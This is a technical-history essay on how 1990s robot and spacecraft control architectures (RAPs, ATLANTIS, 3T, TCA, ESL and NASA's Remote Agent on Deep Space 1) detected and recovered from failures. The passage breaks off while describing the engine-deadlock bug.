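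The original interpreter could do nothing else while it waited for an action to finish, but a robot that takes a minute to cross a room should be able to continue with other tasks. Firby's new interpreter pauses only the method that is waiting. He warned that this could cause an "insidious" kind of conflict, because an available task may run at the wrong moment while the correct next step is blocked. In the kitchen, a cleaning task might start to clear the sink while the filling task waits for water. Programmers had left tasks unordered when the order did not matter, but such tasks could not always run together. Firby therefore required programmers to state explicitly when two steps of a method could run at the same time. Separate top-level tasks could still interfere with each other, and he thought they were almost never truly independent.

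### Why a task ended

Each task in the new system ends in one of eight states.

| State | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The task achieved its purpose | Water reaches the fill line |
| Failure | The task completed unsuccessfully | A skill signals that the pan has slipped |
| Timeout | The time limit expired | No signal arrives within a minute |
| Futile loop | The task kept trying its methods in vain | Both approaches to the tap have failed twice |
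| No method | No method applies | Both sides of the sink are cluttered |
| Constraints | A precondition or constraint is false | The robot is not holding the pan |
| Conflict | Another action needs the same skill or resource | A more urgent task takes control of the arm |
| Evaporate | The task stopped without completing | The larger method finished for another reason |

A task can also return a more specific result, such as "tag not found". The distinctions are useful because they call for different responses. Clearing the counter may help with "no method" but does not help with a crooked spout. The specific result can be lost as it passes up through the packages, because a package normally returns the result of the last method it ran, which is empty if that method contained no suitable wait-for clause. Firby called the rules for passing results upward "somewhat arcane" and added in a footnote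 that this almost certainly meant they were wrong.

The states also determine what goes into memory. In the old system, the code for each primitive action changed memory directly. In the new one, a programmer can attach memory rules to a task at any level. The rules run when the task starts, when it finishes or when an event occurs during it. For example, the task that started a grip on a cup's rim can record that the robot has the cup, while the skill beneath it only signals contact at the fingertips.

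In two of Firby's examples, a robot moves through a building. When it sets off toward a tag, a rule deletes from memory any statement that the robot is at a tag, at a doorway, facing a doorway or through one. If the approach succeeds, another rule adds that the robot is at the new tag. Memory therefore doesn't list the robot at its old position while it moves, or at its destination before it arrives. PLANEX had relied on routines to make such changes, with no record of the larger purpose.

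The second example is leaving a room. When the task succeeds, its rule looks up the room the robot was in, the doorway it went through and the room on the other side, then records the room on the other side as the robot's location. The rule infers this location from the map and the success of the task, without any skill having recognized the new room. If the robot went through the wrong door, or the success signal was false, every later task starts with the wrong room in memory. Putting the update at the right level makes the inference sensible but provides no independent evidence for it.

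### Closed skill groups

The sequencer can interpret a signal only if one arrives. Firby and Swain (1991), in *Symbolic Action, Behavioral Control and Active Vision*, had already described a case in which none does. A robot is told to go ten feet down a hallway that is only five feet long. When it reaches the end, its obstacle-avoidance behaviours stop it. The success monitor signals only after ten feet of travel, so the robot sits there forever.

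Nothing in that hallway has malfunctioned, and the same is true in an example from the vacuum-cleaner paper, where a robot on its way to a desk meets a step it cannot cross. One skill keeps tracking the desk and giving the correct direction, and another keeps trying to move that way while avoiding obstacles, but the robot makes no progress. Firby and Swain concluded that every action needed extra routines to monitor for failure as well as success. A simple one might signal that the robot has been stationary for ten seconds. A robot shuffling back and forth in front of the step would not trigger that signal, so another routine would have to measure progress toward the goal.

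By 1993 Firby was calling a set of skills that worked together toward one goal a skill group. The goal had to be well defined, but the group did not always have to achieve it, because the RAP system could select when to use the group. The group had to signal when it reached the goal, then keep the goal true until the sequencer started the next group. It also had to signal when it was stuck, moving away from its goal, or failing in a potentially dangerous way. A group that always signals one outcome or the other is closed under both success and failure, and Firby held that the RAP system could reliably use only closed groups.

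He thought holding the achieved state was the hardest part to get right, because the layers run at different speeds. When a group for filling a pan signals that the water has reached the line, the sequencer has to collect the event, update memory, select the next task and start its skills. If the filling group only signals, the pan will be overflowing by then. The group has to shut off the tap and keep the pan level without instructions from above. Stopping everything on success would also fail if the robot is holding the pan in the air, because it could spill the water.

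Firby wanted skills to detect their own failures because of the same difference in speed. The sequencer could monitor sensor readings, but he expected it to provide only "loose supervision". A brief slip of the gripper might be over before the interpreter next checked the sensors. Skills were also often better able to detect their own malfunctions. He still allowed programmers to start skills one at a time and monitor them in the sequencer when that made more sense.

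Firby and Swain describe a skill for moving toward a goal that had to meet these requirements. Its inputs are sonar readings and a desired heading, which another skill, such as a visual tracker, can change at any time. It derives five flags from the sonar readings. Two show whether the robot is in immediate danger of colliding on the left or right, and three show whether the way is blocked on the left, on the right or in the center. The danger flags use a shorter distance than the blocked flags, which are meant to preserve a buffer around the robot. These flags are enough for steering, but the skill also has to signal reliably when a closed door, a blocked path or too many moving objects have left the robot stuck. It can't detect this from a single set of flags, because being stuck depends on what has happened over the last several seconds.

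Firby's one method of closing any group was to set a time limit. If no event arrived by then, the action failed. He wrote that programmers would almost always use a timeout to guarantee closure "in the crudest way". A timeout would have rescued the robot in the short hallway, and it requires no knowledge of hallways. It works just as well with skills that never signal anything, including many of the learned policies that robots use now.

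A timeout is crude because elapsed time gives little information about why an action hasn't finished. A robot waiting for people to clear a corridor may need only another five seconds, while one with its wheel caught on a cable may have been stuck since the start. A short limit stops the first robot too soon, but a long one leaves the second pulling against the cable. When the tag-finding action times out, it returns "tag not found". This result is accurate only in the sense that no signal arrived, so a memory rule should not conclude from it that there was no tag. A timeout also gives no protection against a false signal of success. If the fingertip sensors register the edge of the counter instead of the cup, the action ends promptly, as a closed group should, but the hand is empty.

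Firby had no general procedure for doing better, and wrote that defining a useful set of closed skill groups was "currently a black art". His note specifies what the controller must signal and how the sequencer should respond, but leaves the design of each detector to the programmer. For a robot with a dozen skills, designing the detectors is most of the monitoring work, and the programmer has to repeat it for each new combination of skills.

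The note was a proposal and reports no trials. By April 1994, according to Firby and Swain, the new RAP system was controlling the Chicago robot. They had also supplied it to the MITRE Corporation, which used it on a research robot, and to NASA's Johnson Space Center, which used RAPs with a robot and a simulator. The Chicago robot, CHIP, entered an office-cleaning contest in 1995. *Programming CHIP for the IJCAI-95 Robot Competition* (Firby, Prokopowicz, Swain and colleagues, 1996) describes how it scanned an area, picked up the objects it identified and put them in the nearest suitable receptacle. The basic abilities of an autonomous agent listed in *The Animate Agent Architecture* (Firby, 1996) still included confirming that the steps of a plan have had their intended effects.

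### Events that no task is waiting for

Firby ended the 1993 note with a list of reservations, including one about the responsibility for holding a state once the robot had achieved it. He wanted primitive actions to let one group of skills pass control directly to another when a certain event occurred, so that the robot could enter a safe holding mode while the RAP system chose what to do next. Without this, programmers had to build holding behaviour into every skill group.

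The basic design also limits what the robot can notice. The controller sends only the events that the sequencer has enabled, and memory rules run only when a task starts, finishes or receives an event. Firby concluded that truly unexpected events would always go unnoticed unless they directly affected a task in progress. If somebody empties the pan while the robot is fetching a lid, the robot misses it because no task is waiting for a signal about water. A package for closing the tap can detect a handle that sticks while the package is running, but if a person turns the tap back on a minute later, the package is no longer running to detect it.

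A programmer could add a permanent task to watch the tap, which the RAP language supported as a continuous monitor. These monitors ran without the futile-loop check because they might have to run any number of times. Firby called the approach a hack when its only purpose was to record accidental events. The programmer also had to anticipate the event, so monitors did not help with unforeseen ones.

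Firby preferred a separate system for understanding what was happening in the world. The RAP system would record only which tasks it had started and how they had ended. The other system would combine that record with everything else the robot could sense or infer, and it alone would update memory. Firby called his own scheme, in which tasks update memory themselves, "incorrect". Execution could still include checking whether a task had succeeded, but noticing things no task was checking for needed a separate component. He expected building this system to be a big job, and used the memory rules in the meantime.

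## How ATLANTIS and 3T divided the checking among three layers, 1991–1998

Firby's packages put most of the checking in the sequencer, but a complete robot also needed fast control loops below the packages and, for longer jobs, a planner above them. Gat recalls that at least three groups built three-layer systems around 1991, more or less independently. Gat's group built ATLANTIS at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Peter Bonasso's group built a forerunner of 3T and later adopted Firby's packages as its sequencer. Jonathan Connell built SSS, whose middle layer used Brooks's subsumption instead of packages.

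Small robots had shown why a middle layer was useful. Tooth, completed in 1989, fetched foam cups through dozens of trials without failing, but giving it a different task meant rewriting its program. With three layers, a programmer could change the task and leave the control loops alone, but had to decide which layer would detect failures.

### Sorting programs by what they store

Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, traces many difficulties in robot control to implicit predictions in the information a robot stores. If a kitchen robot records at nine o'clock that a pan contains water and acts on that record two minutes later, it is implicitly predicting that nobody has emptied the pan since.

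Brooks and others avoided the problem by storing as little as possible, on the principle that the world is its own best model. But a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its current sensor readings. A wall that reflects sonar away at an angle disappears from those readings, and Gat points out that the robot might benefit from remembering that the wall was there a moment ago.

His solution was to allow each layer a different kind of storage. Programs in the controller should store nothing if possible. Filters that smooth noisy readings are an exception, but anything else stored there has to expire after a fixed time, which limits how long a mistake can cause trouble. The sequencer can keep records of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried, but it should leave searching through possible futures to the deliberator. The deliberator's predictions should cover only predictable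 aspects of the world, so a floor plan is safer to store than a list of where the chairs are.

Gat presented this scheme as a generalization from experience. He used it to explain why three layers kept appearing, but it also limits what each layer can check, because a check compares a sensor reading with something stored. The controller can check whether the pan is level now, or whether the robot has moved in the last few seconds. Detecting that the pan is lighter than it was at the sink requires storing the earlier weight for the whole journey, so that check belongs in the sequencer.

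Musliner and Durfee (1994), in *Predictive sufficiency and the use of stored internal state*, disputed Gat's emphasis on abstraction. Even the fastest control loop acts on a slightly old reading, so it depends on a stored fact remaining true. They argued that the important factor is the length of this delay. In their example, a driverless vehicle sees a green light. The light may have changed by the time the vehicle moves, but yellow lasts at least five seconds, so crossing is safe for at least five seconds after the reading. Detecting the light and crossing take at most three seconds, so the vehicle can go. If it sees a yellow light, it has no record of when the yellow began and cannot rely on any safe time, so their planning system, CIRCA, rejects the crossing.

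If an action needs a statement to be true from time *a* to time *b*, the observation must guarantee it for at least that whole interval. When the kitchen robot sees water in the pan at the sink, that observation would have to guarantee that the water will stay in the pan until the burner step. In a household with people in it, a pan can't be guaranteed to stay full for any length of time, so the robot needs to look again.

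The two positions are closer than they seem. Gat's expiry rule for the controller is a limit on delay, and abstract facts are useful to store largely because they tend to change slowly. Musliner and Durfee's condition is more exact, but designers can apply it only if they know the worst-case times for both the robot and its surroundings.

### Detecting failures instead of preventing them all

In *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, Gat (1992) calls cognizant failure the fundamental design principle of the ATLANTIS sequencer and credits the idea to Firby's 1989 thesis. A cognizant failure is one that the system can detect. Designers cannot make a navigation routine that never fails, but they can try to make one that almost never fails without detecting it. Gat later required this of every program in the controller.

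He preferred detection because it is much easier to achieve than perfect reliability and lets another part of the system correct the problem. The system as a whole can therefore be reliable even if its individual routines often fail.

Suppose a skill for gripping a pan fails half the time, independently on each try. If the skill detects every failure and the sequencer allows three tries, the robot ends up without the pan one time in eight, and the sequencer has a record of the failure. Now suppose the skill misses one failure in ten. After up to three tries, about 8% of runs end with an empty gripper and a report of success. These undetected failures limit how reliable the whole system can become. With unlimited tries, the figure rises to about 9%, because each additional try is another chance to miss a failure.

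Cognizant failure therefore demands more than closing a skill group, which Firby could do with a time limit alone.

Gat's robot Alfred, a cylinder twelve inches across with a ring of twelve sonars, shows how the principle applies to a single skill. Alfred followed walls by keeping a steady distance on a side sonar. If it turned too far toward the wall, the sound bounced away and the distance reading jumped, so a simple control loop would have steered it further toward the wall until it hit. Gat made the skill reject any reading much longer than the last good one and turn Alfred back to the heading it had when it took that reading. If Alfred travelled more than two meters without a good reading, it stopped.

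### The docking example, layer by layer

Bonasso and colleagues illustrate 3T with the example of a robot that repairs equipment on the outside of a space station. The Adversarial Planner (AP), which occupies 3T's deliberator layer, plans for the robot to move to one site, attach itself, unload a repaired camera and detach.

1. AP compares the step's intended effect, that the robot is docked at the site, with the success tests in the sequencer's library. It finds a matching package and puts it on the sequencer's agenda.
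2. The sequencer chooses a method. If memory lists the hull as magnetic, the robot will attach with a magnet, and otherwise with a gripper.
3. The sequencer enables a skill for approaching the site, a skill for attaching, and an event called "docked". In 3T an event is a special kind of skill that watches the outputs of other skills for a particular condition.
4. The skills move the robot while the sequencer waits for a message.
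5. The event detects its condition, and the controller sends the message.
6. A memory rule adds "docked" to the sequencer's memory. The package's success test is now true, so the package ends.
7. AP queries the same memory, finds the effect it wanted, marks the step as done and sends the next one.

The move to the site works the same way. Its event occurs when the end of the docking arm comes within a set distance of the target.

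In 3T, the statement "docked" is the planner's effect, the package's success test and the fact in memory, so nothing has to be translated between the planner and the sequencer. Bonasso and colleagues write in their 1995 account that this also helps catch errors before the robot moves. If no package has a success test that matches a planned effect, the error appears when the programmer defines the planner's action.

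### A false signal at the bottom

Suppose the "docked" event depends on a contact switch, and a loose cable presses the switch while the robot is still drifting beside the hull. The controller sends its message and the memory rule adds "docked". The success test passes, and AP marks the step as done. Before unloading the camera, AP checks that the robot is attached, but it reads this precondition from the sequencer's memory too.

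The false signal has now passed three tests, but all of them used the same switch reading, so together they provide no more evidence than the switch alone. The robot may detect the problem only when it pulls on the camera and moves itself instead. Even then, the sequencer may try another method of unloading, because its memory still lists the robot as docked.

This failure is inferred from the published example and is not a reported accident. A programmer could prevent it by requiring a second signal from a different sensor, or by having the robot tug gently against the hull. Some of the robots did make such checks. When Alfred found what seemed to be a wall, it tried to follow the surface for two meters to rule out a box or another obstacle. Researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center tested a color-seeking robot by showing it the right color and then hiding it. According to Bonasso and colleagues,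 the robot stopped, investigated, and resumed its search when it could not find the color again.

Programmers wrote those checks for particular tasks. 3T allowed a second source of evidence but did not require one, and its designers had no general method for deciding when a sensor reading justified a statement such as "docked". In *Issues on building software for hardware agents* (1995), Hexmoor and Kortenkamp list this as an open problem for all three-layer systems. They found no principled way for the middle layer to turn perceptual data from the layer below into symbols for the planner.

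A correct signal can also be out of date by the time the sequencer reads it. 3T's events latch, meaning they hold a detected condition until the sequencer reads it. Bonasso and colleagues valued this because it freed the sequencer from strict deadlines. But if the magnet releases a moment after making contact, the latched event can still add "docked" to memory. Musliner and Durfee's question of how long an observation stays valid applies to this event as much as to a traffic light.

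Attachment also has to last until the camera is unloaded, so it is a maintained condition. AP could at least respond to its loss if the loss appeared in memory. Elsaesser and Slack report that AP's execution monitor rechecks the preconditions of later steps whenever an observed fact changes, so it can predict a failure before the robot reaches that step. If "pan contains water" disappeared from memory during the walk to the stove, AP could predict that the burner step would fail. It would then remove as few steps as possible and replace them with others that achieved the same purpose.

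In this respect AP resembled PLANEX and SIPE, except that a sequencer now supplied the facts. When Elsaesser and Slack described AP, they were still connecting it to the sequencer. In the basic connection that Bonasso and colleagues later reported, AP updated its model of the world when the sequencer had no goals left to carry out. AP might therefore not respond to a loss in the middle of a step until the step ended, and it could not respond at all unless an event or memory rule had removed the old fact.

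### Which layer handles which failure

Bonasso and colleagues divide failures by the kind of variation that causes them. Skills handle variation in the environment. For example, the trash-collecting robot Chip kept tracking a piece of trash while driving toward it, which corrected for errors in the robot's movement and in its first estimate of where the trash lay. The sequencer handles variation in routine activity, such as an attachment point that turns out to be broken. The planner handles variation in time and resources.

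One fault can involve all three layers. In a simulation of the space-station robot, users could disable attachment points, arm joints and grippers while a plan was running. The robot discovered a broken attachment point only when it tried to attach. The sequencer then picked another from a list and moved the robot there. Meanwhile, the planner adjusted the schedule for the delay. Sometimes the new point was also convenient for the next repair, so the planner dropped the move it had scheduled. If an arm failed, the sequencer used another and the planner changed the arm assignments for later tasks. More serious faults made the planner abandon a site, and if there were enough of them, it sent the robot back to its docking station.

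The division therefore mostly concerns which layer responds. Bonasso and colleagues offer four criteria, which they call preliminary, for assigning any function, including a check, to a layer.

| Criterion | Controller | Sequencer | Deliberator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Cycles of milliseconds; suits tight loops such as obstacle avoidance | Cycles of tenths of a second | Cycles of seconds to tens of seconds; suits slow searches |
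| Bandwidth | Handles images, sonar values and target positions | Receives short messages about events | Reads facts from the sequencer's memory |
| Task requirements | Continuous control | Choice among methods | Looking ahead, sharing out resources and assigning arms or robots |
| Ease of change | Compiled; a change may mean shutting down the robot | Interpreted; programmers can edit packages | Interpreted; programmers can edit planned actions |

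The criteria often split a check between layers. When a robot is looking for a ticket counter, only the sequencer can interpret a short sonar reading. Yu, Slack and Miller (1994), in *A Streamlined Software Environment for Situated Skills*, add that the reading may be too brief for the sequencer to detect, so the sequencer has to set the controller to monitor for it.

The same arrangement would detect water spilled on the way to the stove. When the carrying step begins, the sequencer requests an event if the load on the wrist falls by more than 200 grams. The controller doesn't need information about burners, and the planner doesn't receive a stream of force readings. If the event arrives, a memory rule deletes "pan contains water", and the planner can revise the plan.

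The four criteria help a designer decide where to place a check, but not which checks a task needs. Whoever writes the carrying package, for example, still has to think of spills. The criteria also don't address the quality of the evidence, so a check can satisfy all four and still depend on one loose switch.

### Planner in charge or sequencer in charge

In their 1995 comparison, Bonasso and colleagues describe most of their 3T examples as "planner in control" and ATLANTIS as "sequencer in control". 3T's planner, AP, usually hands steps to the sequencer and waits for the results. The sequencer can choose its own methods, but it has to report whether each routine succeeded so that AP can replan.

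In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts every computation in the deliberator, can stop one before it finishes, and treats the results as advice. Gat gives the example of Robbie, a large JPL test vehicle for Mars rovers, which had to reach three goals on an outdoor course with no advance information about the terrain. After it reached the first goal and set off for the second, its cameras detected obstacles that made the third easier to reach. The deliberator, which was running while Robbie drove, recommended going to the third goal first. The whole route was about forty meters long, and Robbie drove it at roughly two meters a minute.

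The choice affects what happens when a long-range assumption fails. In 3T, a program that holds the whole plan checks the result of every step. In ATLANTIS, this check happens only if the programmer wrote the sequencer to request it. A sequencer without a rule for requesting a fuel check could keep driving the robot successfully from rock to rock until the tank was empty.

In return, ATLANTIS gains robustness. A slow deliberator does not delay the robot's response to an emergency, and Gat reports that the system could still control a robot without the deliberator. SSS, by contrast, put its symbolic top layer inside the control loop, so Connell had to add a table of prepared responses that bypassed that layer when speed was critical.

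A long simulation of ATLANTIS shows both the benefit and a possible drawback of keeping details from the planner. A rover collected rocks, photographed moving "martians" and returned to base for fuel. In one run, the planner calculated that the rover could not collect the last kind of rock and get home safely, so it advised refuelling first. On the way, the rover met an obstacle that its noisy vision system had missed, and went around it without involving the planner. Gat counts this as a success for the design, since the planner did not have to deal with every rock. But a detour uses fuel, so the planner needs an up-to-date fuel level.

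In practice the two systems overlapped. A 3T package could call a special problem solver, such as a route finder, and the ATLANTIS sequencer could request a complete plan. The 3T group also designed a version in which the planner and sequencer would revise the task list simultaneously, but had not implemented it by 1995.

### Evidence from robots and simulations

The evidence for these designs comes from demonstrations, not controlled comparisons. Neither group reports running the same robot on the same task with the checks in different layers, or with some of them removed. Bonasso and colleagues call their insights "qualitative rather than quantitative". They report that giving a robot a new task took much less time than with a subsumption robot, but they give no figures. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp write that robot experiments and environments are hard to reproduce, and that some researchers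 would consider it impossible to compare architectures.

The simulated space-station robot shows most clearly how failures moved between layers, because users could introduce faults during a run. But they chose from faults the system was built to handle, such as a disabled arm or a broken attachment point. Bonasso and colleagues do not describe injecting a false report of success, which would have tested the weakest part of the docking chain. The ATLANTIS simulation ran for over twenty hours and thirty simulated kilometers, but it treated refuelling and rock collection as simple steps, with no real-time model of how they might go wrong.

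When the 3T group moved its space-station software to two physical arms in a NASA test facility, the planner and packages needed almost no changes. Two people were controlling the arms from packages within two weeks, and the system was exchanging parts autonomously within a month. The physical arms also had hardware failures that the layers did not handle by themselves. Bonasso and colleagues write that a human supervisor's ability to restart the controller and rerun the current package was critical to completing several missions.

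Chip, which used no planner, is better evidence for the lower two layers. Bonasso and colleagues report that over many trials it picked up hundreds of pieces of trash and ran for several hours without difficulty. They do not report how often it dropped or missed something, so the result does not show how many of its failures it detected. A MITRE robot that ran errands in an office building used all three layers. If a blocked hallway forced too long a detour, its planner abandoned the goal and sent the robot back to report failure.

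Alfred competed in two events at the 1993 robot contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In the first, where it placed second, it had to leave an office through whichever of three doors the judges opened, then cross an area of obstacles. Alfred tried the doors in turn, heading for each one until its estimated position was outside the office or a time limit passed. It had no test for whether a door was open, so it gave up on a closed door only when the time limit passed.

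In the second event, the robot had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, using a map but without being told its starting position. Gat reports that Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, and that one person had written all its contest software in three days. Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so a person had to signal when one was near. A software bug disrupted that signal during the run, and a person had to intervene. Carnegie Mellon's robot, which came second, was eliminated when its path planner crashed. The result is impressive for three days' work, but a crash in a rival's planner is little evidence of the value of cognizant failure.

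Gat also broke his own design rules in two places in Alfred. When an obstacle lay straight ahead, the controller was supposed to let the sequencer choose whether to turn left or right. The routine that made this choice while the robot wandered needed a record of earlier turns, so by Gat's criterion it belonged in the sequencer, but he wrote it in the controller's language.

The other exception was Alfred's response to collisions. Gat writes that it should ideally have been in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions by a rise in its drive motor current, and by then the collision had already strained the drive mechanism. Stopping would not have relieved the strain, because the motor would have held the wheels in place. The robot had to back up as quickly as possible, so Gat put the response in the controller. He calls this a good example of how designers may have to blur the lines between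 layers "to accommodate reality".

Moving collision handling into the controller made the response faster, but the response no longer depended on the task. The collision routine ran all the time and made the robot back away from anything it hit while moving forward, whatever task the sequencer had selected. This suited Alfred, which never had to push anything. A robot built to nudge doors open would have needed a way for the sequencer to signal to the controller that a collision was part of the task.

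## Languages for failure recovery and the Remote Agent spacecraft test, 1994–2002

Whether a collision counts as a failure depends on what the robot is trying to do. In the 1990s, designers of sequencers disagreed about whether their programming languages should have a built-in concept of failure.

Gat divides sequencing languages by how they treat the results of an action. RAPs treat all results alike, as does PRS, the Procedural Reasoning System that Georgeff and Lansky developed at SRI. ESL, the Execution Support Language that Gat wrote at JPL, singles out one "nominal" result and counts every other as a failure. Fabrice Noreils and Raja Chatila made the same choice at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse. Their architecture for mobile robots separated normal plan execution from error diagnosis and recovery.

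### For and against a normal outcome

One reason to treat outcomes alike is that the meaning of a result depends on the task. If the movement routine reports a failure when Firby's robot cannot move forward, the sequencer has to reverse that label whenever the task is to reach the end of a hallway. RAPs also have little need for a separate failure route, since the interpreter repeats the success test however a method ends. Gat adds that RAPs and PRS are restricted enough for an automated planner to represent its plans in them.

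Giving failure a special status makes programs simpler to write. A programmer can put "fill the pan, carry it, light the burner" in three lines and write the response to a slipping gripper once, although the gripper can slip during any of the three steps. Gat describes ESL as more convenient to use and easier to extend than RAPs or PRS, but harder to analyze. However, ESL is also an extension of Lisp, while RAPs and PRS are complete languages, and that difference alone could explain much of the contrast he draws in convenience and ease of analysis.

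By 1993 the two sides were closer than Gat's division suggests, since Firby's revised tasks could end in "failure" or "timeout" as well as "success". They still differed, mainly over which part of the program classifies an event as a failure. In RAPs, the task that started a skill specifies which events count as failure. In ESL, the routine that detects a problem usually classifies it as a failure, and the routine's caller chooses the response.

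### Handlers on a task tree

The Task Control Architecture (TCA), which Reid Simmons developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also separates normal operation from exceptions. In 1994, Simmons advised programmers to get a robot working in ordinary conditions first and then add responses to the problems that turned up. He used TCA on robots including the Ambler, a six-legged walker.

TCA represents the robot's activity as a task tree. The overall goal is at the root, and each node below it is a smaller task, a command or a monitor. Constraints between nodes set their order, such as requiring filling to end before carrying starts. A monitor tests a condition, once at a particular point or repeatedly over an interval, and triggers an action when the condition is true. A programmer can also attach an exception handler to any node. When a program raises an exception, TCA looks for a matching handler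 at the node where the problem arose, then at its parent, and so on toward the root. The handler can cancel tasks, add new ones or pass the exception further up.

Suppose a monitor on the carrying task raises a "spill" exception if the pan gets lighter. The carrying node has no handler for spills, so TCA moves up to the "heat water" node, whose handler cancels the trip and adds another visit to the sink. The monitor needs no information about burners because the handler is attached to the "heat water" node.

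The handler's position therefore matters. If the carrying node had a handler that retried after every exception, TCA would find that handler first, and the robot would take its half-empty pan to the stove.

### Recovery, clean-up and property locks in ESL

Gat developed ESL from the Lisp macros he had written for Alfred. An ESL routine that detects a problem signals a failure and identifies the cause. The programmer can surround code with recovery procedures for particular causes. One for a slipping gripper might adjust the grip and run the code again, up to a set number of times. If no procedure matches or the retries run out, the failure passes to the surrounding code, much as an exception moves up TCA's tree.

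A clean-up procedure runs when a failure interrupts the code it protects. When a robot is filling a pan, for example, the procedure would close the tap. That is enough if the pan slips while the water is flowing, but not if the tap handle sticks, unless the procedure also checks the tap.

NASA used ESL to write the executive of Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment*, NASA's validation report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, includes an ESL procedure that makes the spacecraft's ion engine thrust at a given level. If the engine is on standby, the procedure makes sure a supporting unit has power, sends the thrust level, waits for confirmation, and then tells the attitude control system to change mode. If the engine is already thrusting, it sends only the new level. In any other state, it signals a failure.

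Confirming a command shows that the spacecraft has reached a state, but it often had to stay in that state for hours. The executive handled this with property locks, which Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

1. A task that needs a property, such as "camera is on", locks it in a table. This prevents another task from turning the camera off.
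2. The task achieves the property, and the table marks it as achieved.
3. A separate database lists the properties that currently hold on the spacecraft.
4. A background program called a daemon compares the lock table with the database whenever either one changes.
5. If a locked and achieved property no longer holds, the executive interrupts the tasks that depend on it and tries to restore it.

In the kitchen, the robot could lock "pan contains water" from the end of filling until the burner step. If a sensor detected a spill on the way, the database would change and the daemon would find the mismatch, even though no step was due to end. The task needs no spill monitor of its own, but the robot still needs a sensor whose readings can change the database entry.

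Restoring one property can break another. On Deep Space 1, the motorized mounts, or gimbals, for the engine and the solar panels communicated through the same electronics board. Switching that board off and on might repair communication with the engine gimbal but would temporarily cut off control of the solar panels. Bernard and colleagues conclude that a recovery must account for everything else the spacecraft is doing, so it may need a sophisticated plan. A list of fixes attached to each routine does not provide such a plan.

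### Planner, executive and Livingstone

Remote Agent had a planner as its deliberator and an executive as its sequencer, and the spacecraft's existing flight software served as the controller. The fourth part, which had no equivalent in 3T or ATLANTIS, was Livingstone, a diagnosis program that inferred the state of the hardware and suggested repairs.

Operators on the ground could give Remote Agent goals instead of timed lists of commands. Its only goals for the experiment were an hour of orbit determination each day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. The planner derived that orbit determination required pictures of asteroids, and that the spacecraft had to turn to point the camera at them. The resulting plan included states, such as "keep the camera on", as well as actions, such as "take pictures". Both occupied stretches of time, so the planner passed down the conditions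 to maintain and the period for which each had to last.

The system responded to faults at two levels. If the camera did not turn on, Livingstone inferred the likely cause and the executive requested a repair from it. The executive carried out the suggested actions one at a time while the original task remained active, which worked as long as the plan had left enough spare time. If every repair failed, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft in standby and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken part. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes a last resort for more serious problems, which was to stop trying to recover and wait for help from Earth.

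It made sense for Remote Agent to try repairs before replanning. A plan had only 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, but took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the spacecraft's processor. Late tests showed that the planner would find no plan within its time limit for about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared contingency procedures in case this happened after a fault.

### Inferring what broke

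Livingstone's model described each component by its possible states, including faulty ones. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model also recorded how the components were connected and what the sensors should show in each state. It used broad categories, such as "current is non-zero", instead of exact numbers.

Bernard and colleagues illustrate the process with a command to turn off a switch. Livingstone registers the command and predicts that no current will flow. A sensor measures 0.3 amps, which a monitoring program converts to "current is non-zero". This contradicts the prediction, so Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of component states that fits the commands and the readings. It infers that the switch is still on and suggests sending the command again.

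A second sensor can change the diagnosis. The model for Deep Space 1 covered 12 power switches, a position sensor for each, and three current sensors, any of which could be faulty. Suppose the position sensor shows that a switch is on, but the current has stopped. A broken position sensor alone would explain both readings. A switch stuck on would explain them only if the current sensor had also failed, so a broken position sensor is normally more likely.

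This kind of evidence was missing in the 3T docking example, where a loose cable could make the robot record itself as docked. A Livingstone model could have checked the contact switch against other readings, such as the robot's movement relative to the hull, but only if those readings were available and a programmer had connected them to docking in the model.

Livingstone could also infer that a component had failed in an unforeseen way, because its models included an "unknown" state for behaviour that none of the listed faults explained. The programmers left out distinctions that would not affect the repair. For example, a switch can stick because its driver has failed or because excessive current has welded it shut, but the model can represent both as one fault if they look the same and call for the same response.

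### The test on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, tested 12 new technologies. The Remote Agent team prepared a 12-hour scenario with a plan made on the ground and a six-day scenario with planning on board. In March 1999, mission managers ruled out switching the camera off after each use, because of possible thermal effects, and limited thrusting to 12 hours. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one. A spacecraft fault on 6 May then delayed the experiment, so the managers skipped the 12-hour scenario.

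The team could not count on hardware failing during the test, so it simulated failures by feeding false sensor values to Remote Agent. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists four simulated faults.

| Date | Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that left the camera on |
| 21 May | Electronics unit not working | Reactivated the unit |
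| 21 May | Faulty sensor | Identified the sensor as the problem, not the device it measured |
| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

In the thruster scenario, Livingstone could narrow the fault down only to one of two valves, but that was enough because the same change of control mode would compensate for either.

The spacecraft kept its ordinary fault-protection software running throughout. The team set Remote Agent to respond slightly sooner so that it could handle a fault first. If Remote Agent took too long, the older software would shut it down and handle the fault. Ground controllers could also shut down Remote Agent with a single command.

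### The engine that stayed on

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May. The planner's search soon differed from its search in ground tests, which worried the team. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets turned out to differ from the ground computer's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, but it still produced a correct plan. Remote Agent then dealt with the stuck camera, took its pictures and started the ion engine.

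At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team realized that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off. Spacecraft data showed that the executive had stopped carrying out the plan but was still running, and everything else appeared healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather more information, then stopped the experiment, which had met an estimated 70% of its objectives.

By late that afternoon, the team had found a deadlock, in which two threads, parts of a program that run alongside each other, each wait for the other. In the code that Havelund and colleagues later analyzed, one thread repeated three steps.

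1. Compare a counter of incoming events with the last recorded value. If it has not changed, wait for the next event.
2. Record the new value.
3. Signal the other thread.

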